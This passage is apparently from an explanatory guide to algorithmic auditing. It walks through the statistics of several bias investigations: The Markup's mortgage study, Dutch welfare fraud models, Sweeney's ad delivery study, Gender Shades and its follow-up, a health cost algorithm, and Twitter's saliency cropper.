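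The gap remained among applicants who were similar on the other variables. Black applicants were "1.8 times as likely" to be refused as white applicants, Native American applicants 1.7 times, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants 1.5 times and Latino applicants 1.4 times.

These numbers are ratios of odds, though, and odds are the chance of refusal divided by the chance of approval. If lenders refuse 10% of white applicants, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.2, or a refusal rate of 16.7%. That is 1.67 times as high as 10%, so the wording exaggerates somewhat. It can exaggerate far more when the ratio is large. By the same method, applicants whose debts took up at least half their income were "45.6 times as likely" to be refused as those with low debts. If lenders refused even 3% of the low-debt group, 45.6 times that rate would be an impossible 137%.

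Martinez also ran the model separately for metropolitan areas and large lenders. A disparity in a metropolitan area counted only if it was statistically significant and the odds ratio was at least 1.5. Requiring both is sensible for the same reason that adverse impact requires both. In 89 areas, the disparity for at least one group met that standard. At seven large lenders, the odds of refusal for Black or Latino applicants were at least double those for white applicants. All seven lenders said that they followed the law, and one, Fairway, said that its own analysis, which controlled for credit, had found no significant disparities.

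### The missing credit scores

The public data still lacked credit scores, which the government withholds to protect privacy. The Mortgage Bankers Association called the analysis flawed for leaving out credit scores and credit histories, and said regulators had been clear that this data alone couldn't be used to assess fair lending. Martinez acknowledged the omission. Among people with the most common type of conventional mortgage, the median white credit score was 35 points higher than the median Black one. The federal consumer finance agency had found that people of colour were refused more often even at the same credit score, but that finding doesn't show how much of the 1.8 disparity would remain after accounting for credit scores.

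Researchers with access to confidential data have since tested the objection, and it holds up well. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that applicants' risk factors explained most of the racial disparity in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors they couldn't observe explained at least part of it. If lenders refuse 10% of white applicants, that gap means an odds ratio of about 1.1 to 1.2. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, also found that the disparities in approval and pricing shrank after accounting for creditworthiness, though they call the remaining disparities "economically meaningful".

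So the 1.8 is probably a poor estimate of how differently lenders treat equally creditworthy people. It better describes how unequal access to mortgages was among people with similar incomes and debts. As with the Apple Card, controlling for credit history leaves out any disadvantage that the credit history itself reflects.

It is also unclear how much the study shows about algorithms. In its headline, The Markup blamed bias hidden in "mortgage-approval algorithms", and most lenders do run applications through automated underwriting software. But the public data omits the software's recommendation, which a lender can override, so Martinez could test only the final decision. Bhutta and colleagues had the recommendations. They found that the software, which isn't given applicants' race, recommended approving minority applicants less often, and that these applicants tended to have lower credit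 scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned.

Officials responded without waiting for the better data. The Markup's *Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement* (2021) describes a press conference, two months after the study, at which Attorney General Merrick Garland promised action against "modern-day redlining". Redlining means denying loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. The study didn't measure this, because Martinez had compared individual applicants while holding the neighbourhood's racial make-up constant.

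### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, obtained the algorithm itself, which neither American investigation had done. It had sent freedom-of-information requests to public bodies across Europe about software used to detect welfare fraud, and most disclosed little. Rotterdam eventually released its model, and the reporters also obtained the data behind it. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published the results in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

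Rotterdam had used the model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. It calculated a risk score from 315 pieces of information, including a person's age, sex and command of Dutch, and some caseworkers' subjective impressions. Because the reporters could run the model themselves, they could change one trait of an invented person and see how the score changed, much as researchers change the name on a résumé in a correspondence study. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score.

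This is stronger evidence about cause than ProPublica or Martinez had, since nothing else about the invented person changed. But it doesn't give an error rate. To calculate one, the reporters would have needed to know which recipients had broken the rules, including those the city never investigated.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for closer review. It used 15 characteristics and left out sex, age and nationality. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated it together. This time the city let the reporters examine the model and its test results, which made the work closer to a cooperative audit. The magazine published its account as *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

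An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, even though the model didn't use nationality. The developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases influenced the model more than others, and the disparity shrank. In 2023 the city tried the new version on real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped the project.

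If Amsterdam had stopped after testing on past cases, it could have reported in good faith that it had largely removed the bias. The pilot is a good reason to treat a fairness result as provisional until someone has reproduced it on the people the system will be used on.

### What journalism selects for

All four investigations depended on records that a government held and was willing or legally required to release. ProPublica chose a county in a state with strong open-records laws, and Martinez used data that lenders have to report. Private companies have few such duties. Employers don't publish lists of the applicants they reject, so reporters who test hiring tools generally have to supply their own applicants.

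Reporters also look for people whose experience makes the numbers matter to readers. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the main COMPAS article, contrasts Brisha Borden, a young Black woman whom the tool rated high risk but who was not charged with any new crime, with Vernon Prater, a white man rated low risk who later broke into a warehouse. The Markup's mortgage story, distributed through the Associated Press, describes a Black woman who was refused a loan because she was a contractor, although her white co-workers who were also contractors had mortgages.

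Such cases are worth reporting, but a reporter chooses them already knowing the outcomes. In the Broward data, 349 white defendants were rated higher-risk and did not reoffend, and 532 Black defendants were rated low-risk and did. A reporter could have paired one defendant from each of these groups and written an equally true story that suggested the opposite bias. Readers need the table to tell which kind of pair is more typical.

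It also helps to have a clear comparison, ideally between groups that readers already suspect are treated differently. ProPublica's analysis contained another disparity, between men and women, that got far less attention. Among defendants with a high-risk score, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of women. COMPAS therefore failed Northpointe's own test, because the same rating meant a different risk for men and women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use.

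## How do academics turn one finding into a repeatable audit?

Reporters mostly work with records kept by others, while academics more often create their own test inputs, such as a list of names or a set of photographs. Other researchers can then run the same inputs through a later version of the system or a competitor's. Two of the best-known academic audits began with something that happened to the researcher herself.

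### An advertisement about an arrest

In 2012 a Google search for Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, brought up an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The Harvard Crimson (2012) reported that she ran the search herself, while The Boston Globe's *Harvard professor spots Web search bias* (2013) credits a colleague. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records. Sweeney paid its fee and found that it had no arrest record for her. It had arrest records under the names of three women called Jill, but searches for those names brought up neutral advertisements. She suspected that the wording depended on whether a first name sounded Black.

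To test this, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, used 63 first names that parents had given far more often to babies of one race. Most came from the résumé experiment and from a study of California birth records. The advertisements appeared only when a search matched a full name the advertiser had bid on, so she also needed real people's surnames. She collected 2,184 full names by searching for phrases such as "Ebony PhD" and by looking up first names on a people-search site. She then used photographs of these people to check how well the names indicated race. Black people appeared in 88% of the pictures for Black-identifying names, though in only 48% of those for Jamal, and white people appeared in 96% of the pictures for white-identifying names.

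That autumn she searched for every name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's advertisements. She cleared the browser's stored data each time so earlier searches would not affect later ones.

| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate ads on Reuters | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, ads suggesting an arrest | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
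| Instant Checkmate ads on Google | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, ads suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

The gap on Reuters has a z-score of about 3.8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Sweeney also calculated an impact ratio, treating a neutral advertisement as the favourable outcome. On Reuters the ratio was 40% divided by 52%, or 0.77, just below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. On Google it was 8% divided by 20%, or 0.40. The gap was 12 percentage points on both sites, and Google's ratio was lower only because neutral advertisements were rarer there.

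These comparisons leave out every search that produced no Instant Checkmate advertisement. Across all the names she searched for, Google showed about 40 arrest advertisements per 100 Black-identifying names and 4 per 100 white-identifying ones. On Reuters the figures were 35 and 23. So most of the disparity on Google was in whether the company's advertisement appeared at all, which her main test did not measure. The tenfold difference needs some caution, because she ran the searches at different times and used software for over a third of them.

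The rate of arrest wording also varied widely between individual names. Sweeney's abstract cites DeShawn, with arrest wording in 86% of the company's advertisements on Reuters, and Jill, with 23%. But Dustin, a white-identifying name, had 81%, and Imani, a Black-identifying one, had 25%. Because advertisements for people with the same first name tended to be alike, they were not fully independent observations, so the z of 3.8 probably overstates the certainty somewhat.

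Sweeney could not tell what caused the pattern. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest wording for Black-identifying names, though its founders told her that they assigned wording by groups of last names. Clicks on the advertisements might also have produced the pattern. An advertiser could submit several versions of an advertisement, which Google showed equally often at first, before favouring whichever got more clicks. If people clicked on the arrest version more often when the name sounded Black, Google's software would show it more often for such names, even if nobody at either company intended this. The way Google stored advertisements for quick delivery might also have contributed.

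Outsiders can't separate these causes by looking only at the final advertisement, but they can rule some out by buying advertisements themselves. Bandy describes a 2019 audit in which Lambrecht and Tucker placed Facebook advertisements for science and technology careers, with settings that favoured neither sex. The advertisements still reached fewer women than men, so the advertiser's targeting could not explain the difference.

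### Building a test from photographs

Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab when face-tracking software she was using for a project failed to detect her face. She is Black, and the software worked once she put on a white mask. The problem might have been limited to that program or caused by the lighting in the room, so she needed to test many faces to find out whether commercial face software had a wider problem with dark skin.

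The standard collections of faces had too few darker-skinned people to be much use. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled two of them by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 people, and 86.2% of the other. IJB-A included only about 22 darker-skinned women, so a system could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95%.

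So they built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin types. The photographs were public and free to use, and the politicians' names and titles helped establish their sex.

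The researchers labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category can look very different. Three people rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and a dermatologist settled the final labels. For the analysis, the researchers combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another, which reduced the effect of small labelling mistakes. The benchmark had about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

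In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the photographs through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company, that label a face as male or female. The software that had failed for Buolamwini had a different task, detecting whether a face was present. Using sex labels let the researchers check each answer and compare the three companies on the same faces. But the test relied on the products' assumption that everyone is visibly male or female, and it could not measure how often software fails to detect a dark-skinned face.

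| Share of faces mislabelled | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
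| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but the figures only add up if they are the share of each group's faces that the software got wrong.)

### What the averages hid

Microsoft's product labelled about 94% of the faces in the benchmark correctly. Of the roughly 80 it mislabelled, about 56 were of darker-skinned women, who made up only a fifth of the benchmark.

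The researchers compared error rates for each combination of sex and skin type. Separate comparisons would have revealed a problem, but an auditor who looked only at skin type would have missed that it was almost entirely limited to women. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.7% of lighter-skinned people. Among women, the error rate was 34.5% for those with darker skin and 6.0% for those with lighter skin, while among men the rates were 0.7% and 0.8%.

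In principle, comparing error rates separately by gender and by skin tone can miss a disparity. Suppose a system mislabels 20 of 100 darker-skinned women and 20 of 100 lighter-skinned men, but none of 100 darker-skinned men or 100 lighter-skinned women. The error rate is then 10% for women, men, darker-skinned people and lighter-skinned people, so neither comparison reveals the disparity.

Combining traits quickly shrinks the groups. Splitting the 1,270 faces by sex, all six skin types and three age bands would create 36 groups with an average of 35 people each, enough to measure only large differences. Auditors therefore have to decide which combinations matter most.

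Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the benchmark were African and most of the lighter-skinned people were European, and the European photographs tended to be of higher quality. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African photographs, which were consistent in quality and included both skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on anyone else in these photographs. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The researchers did not claim that skin colour itself caused the errors. It might be associated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

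### Did publication improve the products?

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017 and published it, naming the companies, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
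|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days of receiving the paper and the others after about six months. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement for darker-skinned women had not reduced overall accuracy. Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

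Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a control group for the results in the table, because nobody tested them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have improved by more than IBM's without the company being named. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they could not compare rates of improvement. They also chose Amazon because it was promoting its product to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study.

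There is other evidence that publication mattered. Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The improvements were also largest for darker-skinned women, the group for which the study had found the most errors. General progress in the field could explain some of this, since there was more room to improve for them than for lighter-skinned men. Still, publication probably caused, or at least hastened, much of the change at Microsoft and IBM. The evidence that it influenced Face++ is mostly the timing. Kairos's results suggest that knowing about the problem was not enough to fix it within six months.

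The size of the improvement also depends on who measured it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women when it replicated the test itself, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the faces on which its software was more than 99% confident. As in Amazon's dispute with the ACLU, the two sides had tested the software at different settings.

A more serious objection is that a company can improve its score on one benchmark without fixing the wider problem. The researchers had not given the companies the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, but the paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild it from the parliaments' websites. Even without rebuilding it, a company could concentrate on the groups and the task it expected the next audit to cover. Raji and Buolamwini recognised this risk and suggested testing the products on a separate set of faces. By 2018 Microsoft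 was misclassifying only about four of the 271 darker-skinned women, so the original photographs could hardly measure further progress.

There is also good reason to doubt that the improvement carried over to other tasks. In 2019, US government tests of 189 algorithms that match one face to another found that many produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The follow-up also left out any face that a product failed to detect, so Buolamwini's original problem would not have counted as an error.

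The remedy had problems of its own. To make its training data more varied, IBM collected faces from photographs on Flickr without asking the people who had posted them to take part in face recognition research. A more accurate product may also be no less harmful if the police use it to follow people who have done nothing wrong.

### When the system predicts the wrong thing

Both of these audits compared a system's output across groups. Some harms come from what the system's makers asked it to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Patients with the highest scores could join a programme that gave them more attention from nurses and doctors. The software did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on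 the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, who went on to cost roughly the same at any given score. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients cost less than white patients with the same illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The researchers estimated that choosing patients by health would have raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

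More accurate predictions would not have helped. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees a doctor every month and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work to go and costs $6,000. Software that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower. An auditor who checks the accuracy of those predictions will find no error for either patient or either race.

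The COMPAS data similarly used arrests as a proxy for crimes, but nobody could check that proxy. Here the researchers had the patients' diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the score with a separate measure of need. An outsider with black-box access would have seen only the scores and could not have found the fault. The researchers then worked with the software's maker on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the disparity in illness by 84%.

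An auditor who writes a testable claim has to decide what the system should predict before measuring how well it does so. If the auditor adopts the maker's target, any mistake in that target will carry over to the audit.

### What academics have audited

Bandy's 2021 review shows that academics had spread their attention unevenly. Of its 62 audits, 25 covered search engines, 12 advertising, eight recommendations, five prices and five computer vision. The other seven covered criminal justice, language software and maps combined. Health care does not appear in its tables. ProPublica's COMPAS investigation is also missing, because the review excluded journalism.

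Google was the subject of 30 audits, followed by Facebook with eight and Amazon and YouTube with five each. Google's influence is one good reason for the imbalance, but convenience probably played a part. Anyone can type a query into a search engine and save the results. Thirty audits used scraping, the most common method, while only four examined code.

Repeated testing of the same system allowed researchers to correct some popular suspicions. Most audits that looked for "echo chambers" in personalised search found little sign of them, despite many people's fears that users would see only results that confirmed their views. One audit compared political searches by 350 Dutch users and found no substantial differences due to personalisation. But the choice of searches matters. When a team in New Zealand used queries that public officials might make at work, personalisation removed up to 20%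 of the relevant results.

Audits also disagreed about whether Google favours one political side. Several found that its results leaned slightly left, though one of these also found that Google's ranking moved the average slightly right. Another found almost no difference between searches for Democrats and Republicans. Readers can't interpret such results without knowing what the auditor compared them with, so Bandy lists a convincing baseline among the ingredients of a good audit. He also warns that, with enough measures to try, an auditor can nearly always find one that suggests discrimination and a company one that suggests fairness.

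The gaps he identified include:

- discrimination by recommendation systems and language software, with one audit each
- discrimination against people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, as in *Gender Shades*
- Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn
- systems used in languages other than English
- replications of earlier audits

Later work has begun to fill some of these gaps. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) updates Bandy's review with 176 papers on online platforms and examines which countries and languages they cover, which Bandy had not studied. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) audits advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) applies a neglected method, the code audit, to a neglected company, X (formerly Twitter). *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits that consider how the parts of an AI system work together, and the studies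 it includes extend to clinical AI and the screening of job candidates.

Some of the earlier work did cover hiring. One audit in Bandy's review found that men ranked above women with equivalent features in candidate searches on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. Another found that workers perceived as Black tended to rank lower on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Researchers could run these searches themselves, as any employer or customer can. Software that screens applicants is much harder to access, because normally only the employer sees its results. Researchers at Northeastern University audited one such tool in 2021 with the cooperation of its maker, pymetrics.

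## What happened when Twitter tested its users' claims about image cropping?

*Gender Shades* and Sweeney's study of advertisements each began with one researcher's experience and one set of test inputs, but Twitter, its users and independent researchers all tested the company's image cropper with their own pictures. Their results differed, and the reasons are easier to work out because Twitter eventually published the model and its code.

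### How the cropper worked

Twitter's feed showed a cropped preview of each photograph to save space and keep image sizes consistent. At first the company positioned the crop by detecting faces. In January 2018 it switched to saliency, a prediction of how likely people are to look at each part of an image.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how Twitter's program cropped photographs. Twitter trained a neural network on three public collections of eye-tracking data, which record where people look in a picture. The network divided each new photograph into a grid and gave every point a saliency score. High scores tended to fall on people, text, objects and high-contrast backgrounds. If the left and right sides had almost the same scores, the program cropped to the centre. Otherwise it trimmed the height or width so that the highest-scoring point stayed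 in the preview.

When two people were far apart in a picture, the preview had room for only one of them, usually the one with the highest score.

### The posts of September 2020

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. His screenshots showed both men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland. Shen and colleagues recount that he then flipped the image, swapping the men's positions, and the preview still showed him.

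The next day Tony Arcieri, a programmer, posted tall pictures with Senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested the software was picking out McConnell's red tie, so Arcieri swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Inverting the colours of the whole image did change the result, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020). By then his first post had more than 76,000 retweets.

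These controls made position and tie colour unlikely explanations, and the inverted image suggested that light and dark mattered. But Arcieri used the same two men each time, so his pictures couldn't show how often the cropper would choose a white face over a Black one.

According to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm*, Twitter apologised, and a spokesperson said the company had tested the model before launch and "did not find evidence of racial or gender bias", but clearly had more analysis to do. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the original test. Staff put two faces into one image in random order and recorded which face had the highest saliency score. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. The company admitted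 it should have published the method at launch so that outsiders could repeat it.

With 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. Twitter could easily have missed a moderate bias.

### Ninety-two pairs of faces

A few hours after the row began, the AI researcher Vinay Prabhu tried to go beyond anecdotes by counting which faces Twitter's previews showed. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping* reports that he posted 92 pictures, each with a Black face and a white face on a plain white background. He took the faces from the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits. The preview showed the Black face in 52 pictures and the white face in 40.

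That is the opposite of what the viral posts suggested, but it is weak evidence of a preference in either direction. A cropper with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, and the result is consistent with a cropper that chooses Black faces between 46% and 67% of the time.

In VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*, Prabhu said that people were already using the split to argue that the cropper wasn't racist. He was reconsidering a larger experiment because it might encourage them, though he eventually ran one. He also thought that no later adjustment could make saliency cropping unbiased.

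### Twitter's second test

Yee and her co-authors worked at Twitter, so their study was an internal audit, but the company published it along with the code. They used photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records many people's gender and ethnic group. After dropping the smaller groups, they had 621 photographs of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men.

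The researchers compared these four groups in all six possible pairs. For each pair, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side, and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times. Their standard was demographic parity, which requires that groups receive an outcome at equal rates, so each group's photograph should contain the highest-scoring point in half of the draws.

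The table gives the result for white women and Black men, along with the figures in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The last column gives the impact ratio.

| Comparison | Favoured group | How often | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% | 0.57 |
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
| White women and Black women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
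| White people and Black people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White men and Black men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |

Users were right that the cropper favoured white faces, but it did so far less consistently than in Arcieri's pictures. It favoured women over men by a larger margin, although users had reported cases in which it chose men over women.

Yee and colleagues define disparate impact as a ratio below a threshold, but do not set one. Under the four-fifths rule, the overall gap between women and men would be large enough to warrant scrutiny, but the one between white and Black people would not. The researchers relied on statistical significance instead. With 10,000 draws the margin of error is one percentage point, so they counted any share above 51% as a sign of favouritism.

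That margin covers only the effect of random sampling within this collection. The test reused the same 213 photographs of white women many times, and a different 213 might have scored differently. A rough calculation that treats the photographs as the sample gives a margin of about three points for the comparison between white and Black men. The two-point gap between them may therefore not hold for other photographs, though the seven-point gap between white and Black women probably would.

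These figures also help explain why Twitter's first test found nothing. If the true rate for white faces was 54%, a test with 200 trials had about a one-in-five chance of finding a significant result. But it had a nearly two-in-three chance of detecting the gap between women and men, so the first set of faces may also have differed in some way.

### How the surroundings changed the result

The researchers then scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, instead of joining the photographs first. The preference for women remained. The preference for white faces shrank among women, while the results among men now favored Black men.

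A face's score therefore depended partly on what was next to it. Yee and colleagues suggest that contrast might be responsible, since most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. Dark eyes also stand out more on light skin, and make-up may add contrast to women's faces. They note that Prabhu's 92 pairs fit this explanation, because the preference switched to Black faces on a white background. They call the explanation speculative, and they did not study whether the viewers in the eye-tracking data had looked more at some groups than others.

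A larger experiment on a white background counts against part of this explanation. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, returned to the Chicago portraits and copied the layout of Arcieri's picture, with a face at each end of a tall image and a white block between them. They made 500 images for each of the same six pairings and tested software from Twitter, Google and Apple. For Apple, they combined the company's saliency scores with Twitter's cropping method. Four of the pairings put a Black person with a white person, which gives 2,000 images:

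| Software | Kept the Black face | Kept the white face | Kept the blank middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 605 | 1,395 | 0 |
| Google | 969 | 600 | 431 |
| Apple | 1,533 | 467 | 0 |

Despite the white background, Twitter's software kept the white face in 70% of these images. When the pair was a white woman and a Black man, it kept the white woman 90% of the time. Google's and Apple's software more often kept the Black face. When the researchers tried the picture that had made the case famous, Google's software would have shown Obama, and Apple's scores were highest on McConnell's red tie, as the tie theory had predicted for Twitter's.

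Prabhu and colleagues warn that a small change in lighting, background or image shape could radically alter these rates, making it "worryingly easy" to get whatever result somebody wanted. So 54% and 70% can both be correct, each for its own set of images. Neither study sampled the pictures people posted on Twitter, so neither can show how often the site's previews left out Black users or their friends.

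### Argmax bias

Yee and colleagues also saw a problem in the rule of always choosing the highest score. They call this problem argmax bias, after "argmax", the mathematical term for the input that gives the largest value.

If the two people in a photograph have top scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the cropper will show the first person every time, even though the difference is trivial. If 1,000 users post the photograph, every preview will leave out the second person, and viewers may come to associate the event with the first. A cropper that picked between the two at random, in proportion to their scores, would show the second person in about 490 of the previews.

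The rule can have the same effect across many photographs. If every white face scored 0.51 and every Black face 0.49, every preview of a mixed pair would show the white face. Argmax can turn a slight difference in scores into a large difference in who appears, though it can't produce a gap between groups whose scores follow the same distribution. The paper does not measure how much of Twitter's disparity came from this effect and leaves that to later work.

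Picking points at random would reduce the problem, but the same photograph could then get a different crop each time, sometimes a bad one. If a photograph has two faces at opposite ends, averaging the best points would center the crop on the empty space between them.

### Crops of women's bodies

In January 2019, long before Madland's post, the news site VentureBeat tweeted an article with a picture of two men and two women who worked in AI. The preview showed the men's heads but cut off the women's and focused on their chests. Few users joined in complaining about the crop, and Shen and colleagues found that the complaint had little effect. It got somewhat more attention when users revived it in September 2020.

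Yee and colleagues used a picture from the same article to illustrate argmax bias. The picture's top and bottom halves had almost equal scores, and using the second-highest-scoring point instead of the highest moved the crop from the bottom half to the top.

Some users suspected a "male gaze", meaning that the model had learned to treat women's bodies as the most interesting part of a picture. To test this, the researchers randomly selected 100 pictures of men and 100 of women from tall photographs with more than one high-scoring region. For each gender, at most three crops missed the head, and those landed on things like jersey numbers and badges. A smaller check of ten photographs per gender showing exposed skin gave similar results.

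Prabhu and colleagues had noticed that many of the bad crops on Twitter came from red-carpet events. They collected 336 full-length photographs of women at such events, all in front of logo-covered backdrops. Twitter's cropper focused on the woman's body in 138 of them, or 41%. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across albums.

Three failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%, so chance can't explain the difference between the two studies. The photographs can explain it, because many of the red-carpet pictures were 2,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, and the preview kept the full width but only about 1,120 pixels of the height. If the highest score fell on a logo beside the woman's waist, the preview cut out her face. If it fell on a logo near her head, the preview happened to include her face.

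Both studies therefore trace the bad crops mainly to text and logos. Yee and colleagues had good reason to doubt that the model was drawn to women's bodies as such, but their sample made the resulting crops look rare, and they weren't rare in one common kind of photograph. The red-carpet collection included no men, so it can't show whether men in front of the same backdrops would have been cropped better. The bad crops were avoidable, since on the same photographs Google's software failed to include the whole face only three times and Apple's always included it. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove those products are better in general.

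### What parity could not settle

Yee and colleagues were mainly concerned with representational harm, the harm done by how a group is depicted or ignored. They argued that testing for demographic parity could not detect all of this harm, and they did not recommend adjusting the model until every comparison came out at 50%.

The meaning of a crop depends on the picture. The researchers ask readers to imagine a photograph of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, and how differently a crop would come across if the two were software engineers or criminals. If there were 50 photographs of engineers and 50 of criminals, and the preview always showed the lighter-skinned engineer and the darker-skinned criminal, each group would appear in exactly half of the previews and the cropper would satisfy parity. An auditor could catch this by testing the two kinds of picture separately, but would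 first have to think of that distinction, and people post pictures of almost anything.

Viewers also can't see why the software chose a crop. Someone who sees a preview of a woman's chest doesn't know that the software gave its highest score to a number on her shirt. Because the media have so often presented women as sexual objects, the researchers thought such a preview could demean her whatever its cause.

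The researchers' broadest objection was that parity takes for granted that software should choose the crop. The person posting the picture had no say, and would have had none even if the cropper had treated every group the same. This is an argument about who should decide, so no measurement of the cropper's output could confirm or refute it. The measurements were still useful because they showed that the racial gap was real but modest and that the gender gap ran in the opposite direction from what users had claimed. But the researchers' recommendation to remove the cropper did not depend on those results.

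### How Twitter removed the cropper

Twitter had started to move away from automatic cropping before the study came out. Dantley Davis, its chief design officer, said in the first days of the controversy that the company should stop cropping images altogether. On 1 October 2020, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping. In March 2021 it began to show some mobile users whole photographs, and in May it extended this to all mobile users and gave people an accurate preview before they posted. Twitter published the study's results the same month and concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". Given this sequence, the public complaints probably did more than the study to end automatic cropping.

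The change applied only to photographs of standard shapes, so it would not have covered the picture of McConnell and Obama, which was about five times as tall as it was wide. Even after a public contest to find further faults in the cropper, a company spokesperson still described its removal as "a work in progress" in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*. It had yet to be removed from the website.

Removing automatic cropping was also an unusually easy remedy, because Twitter could show everyone in the photograph. An employer with one vacancy still has to turn people down, even if it stops using a hiring algorithm.

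### The first bias bounty

Yee told Tech Brew that the study was "pretty limited in scope", partly because it had reduced race to Black and white. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, proposed a similar contest, called a bias bounty, that pays outsiders for finding harmful behaviour in a system.

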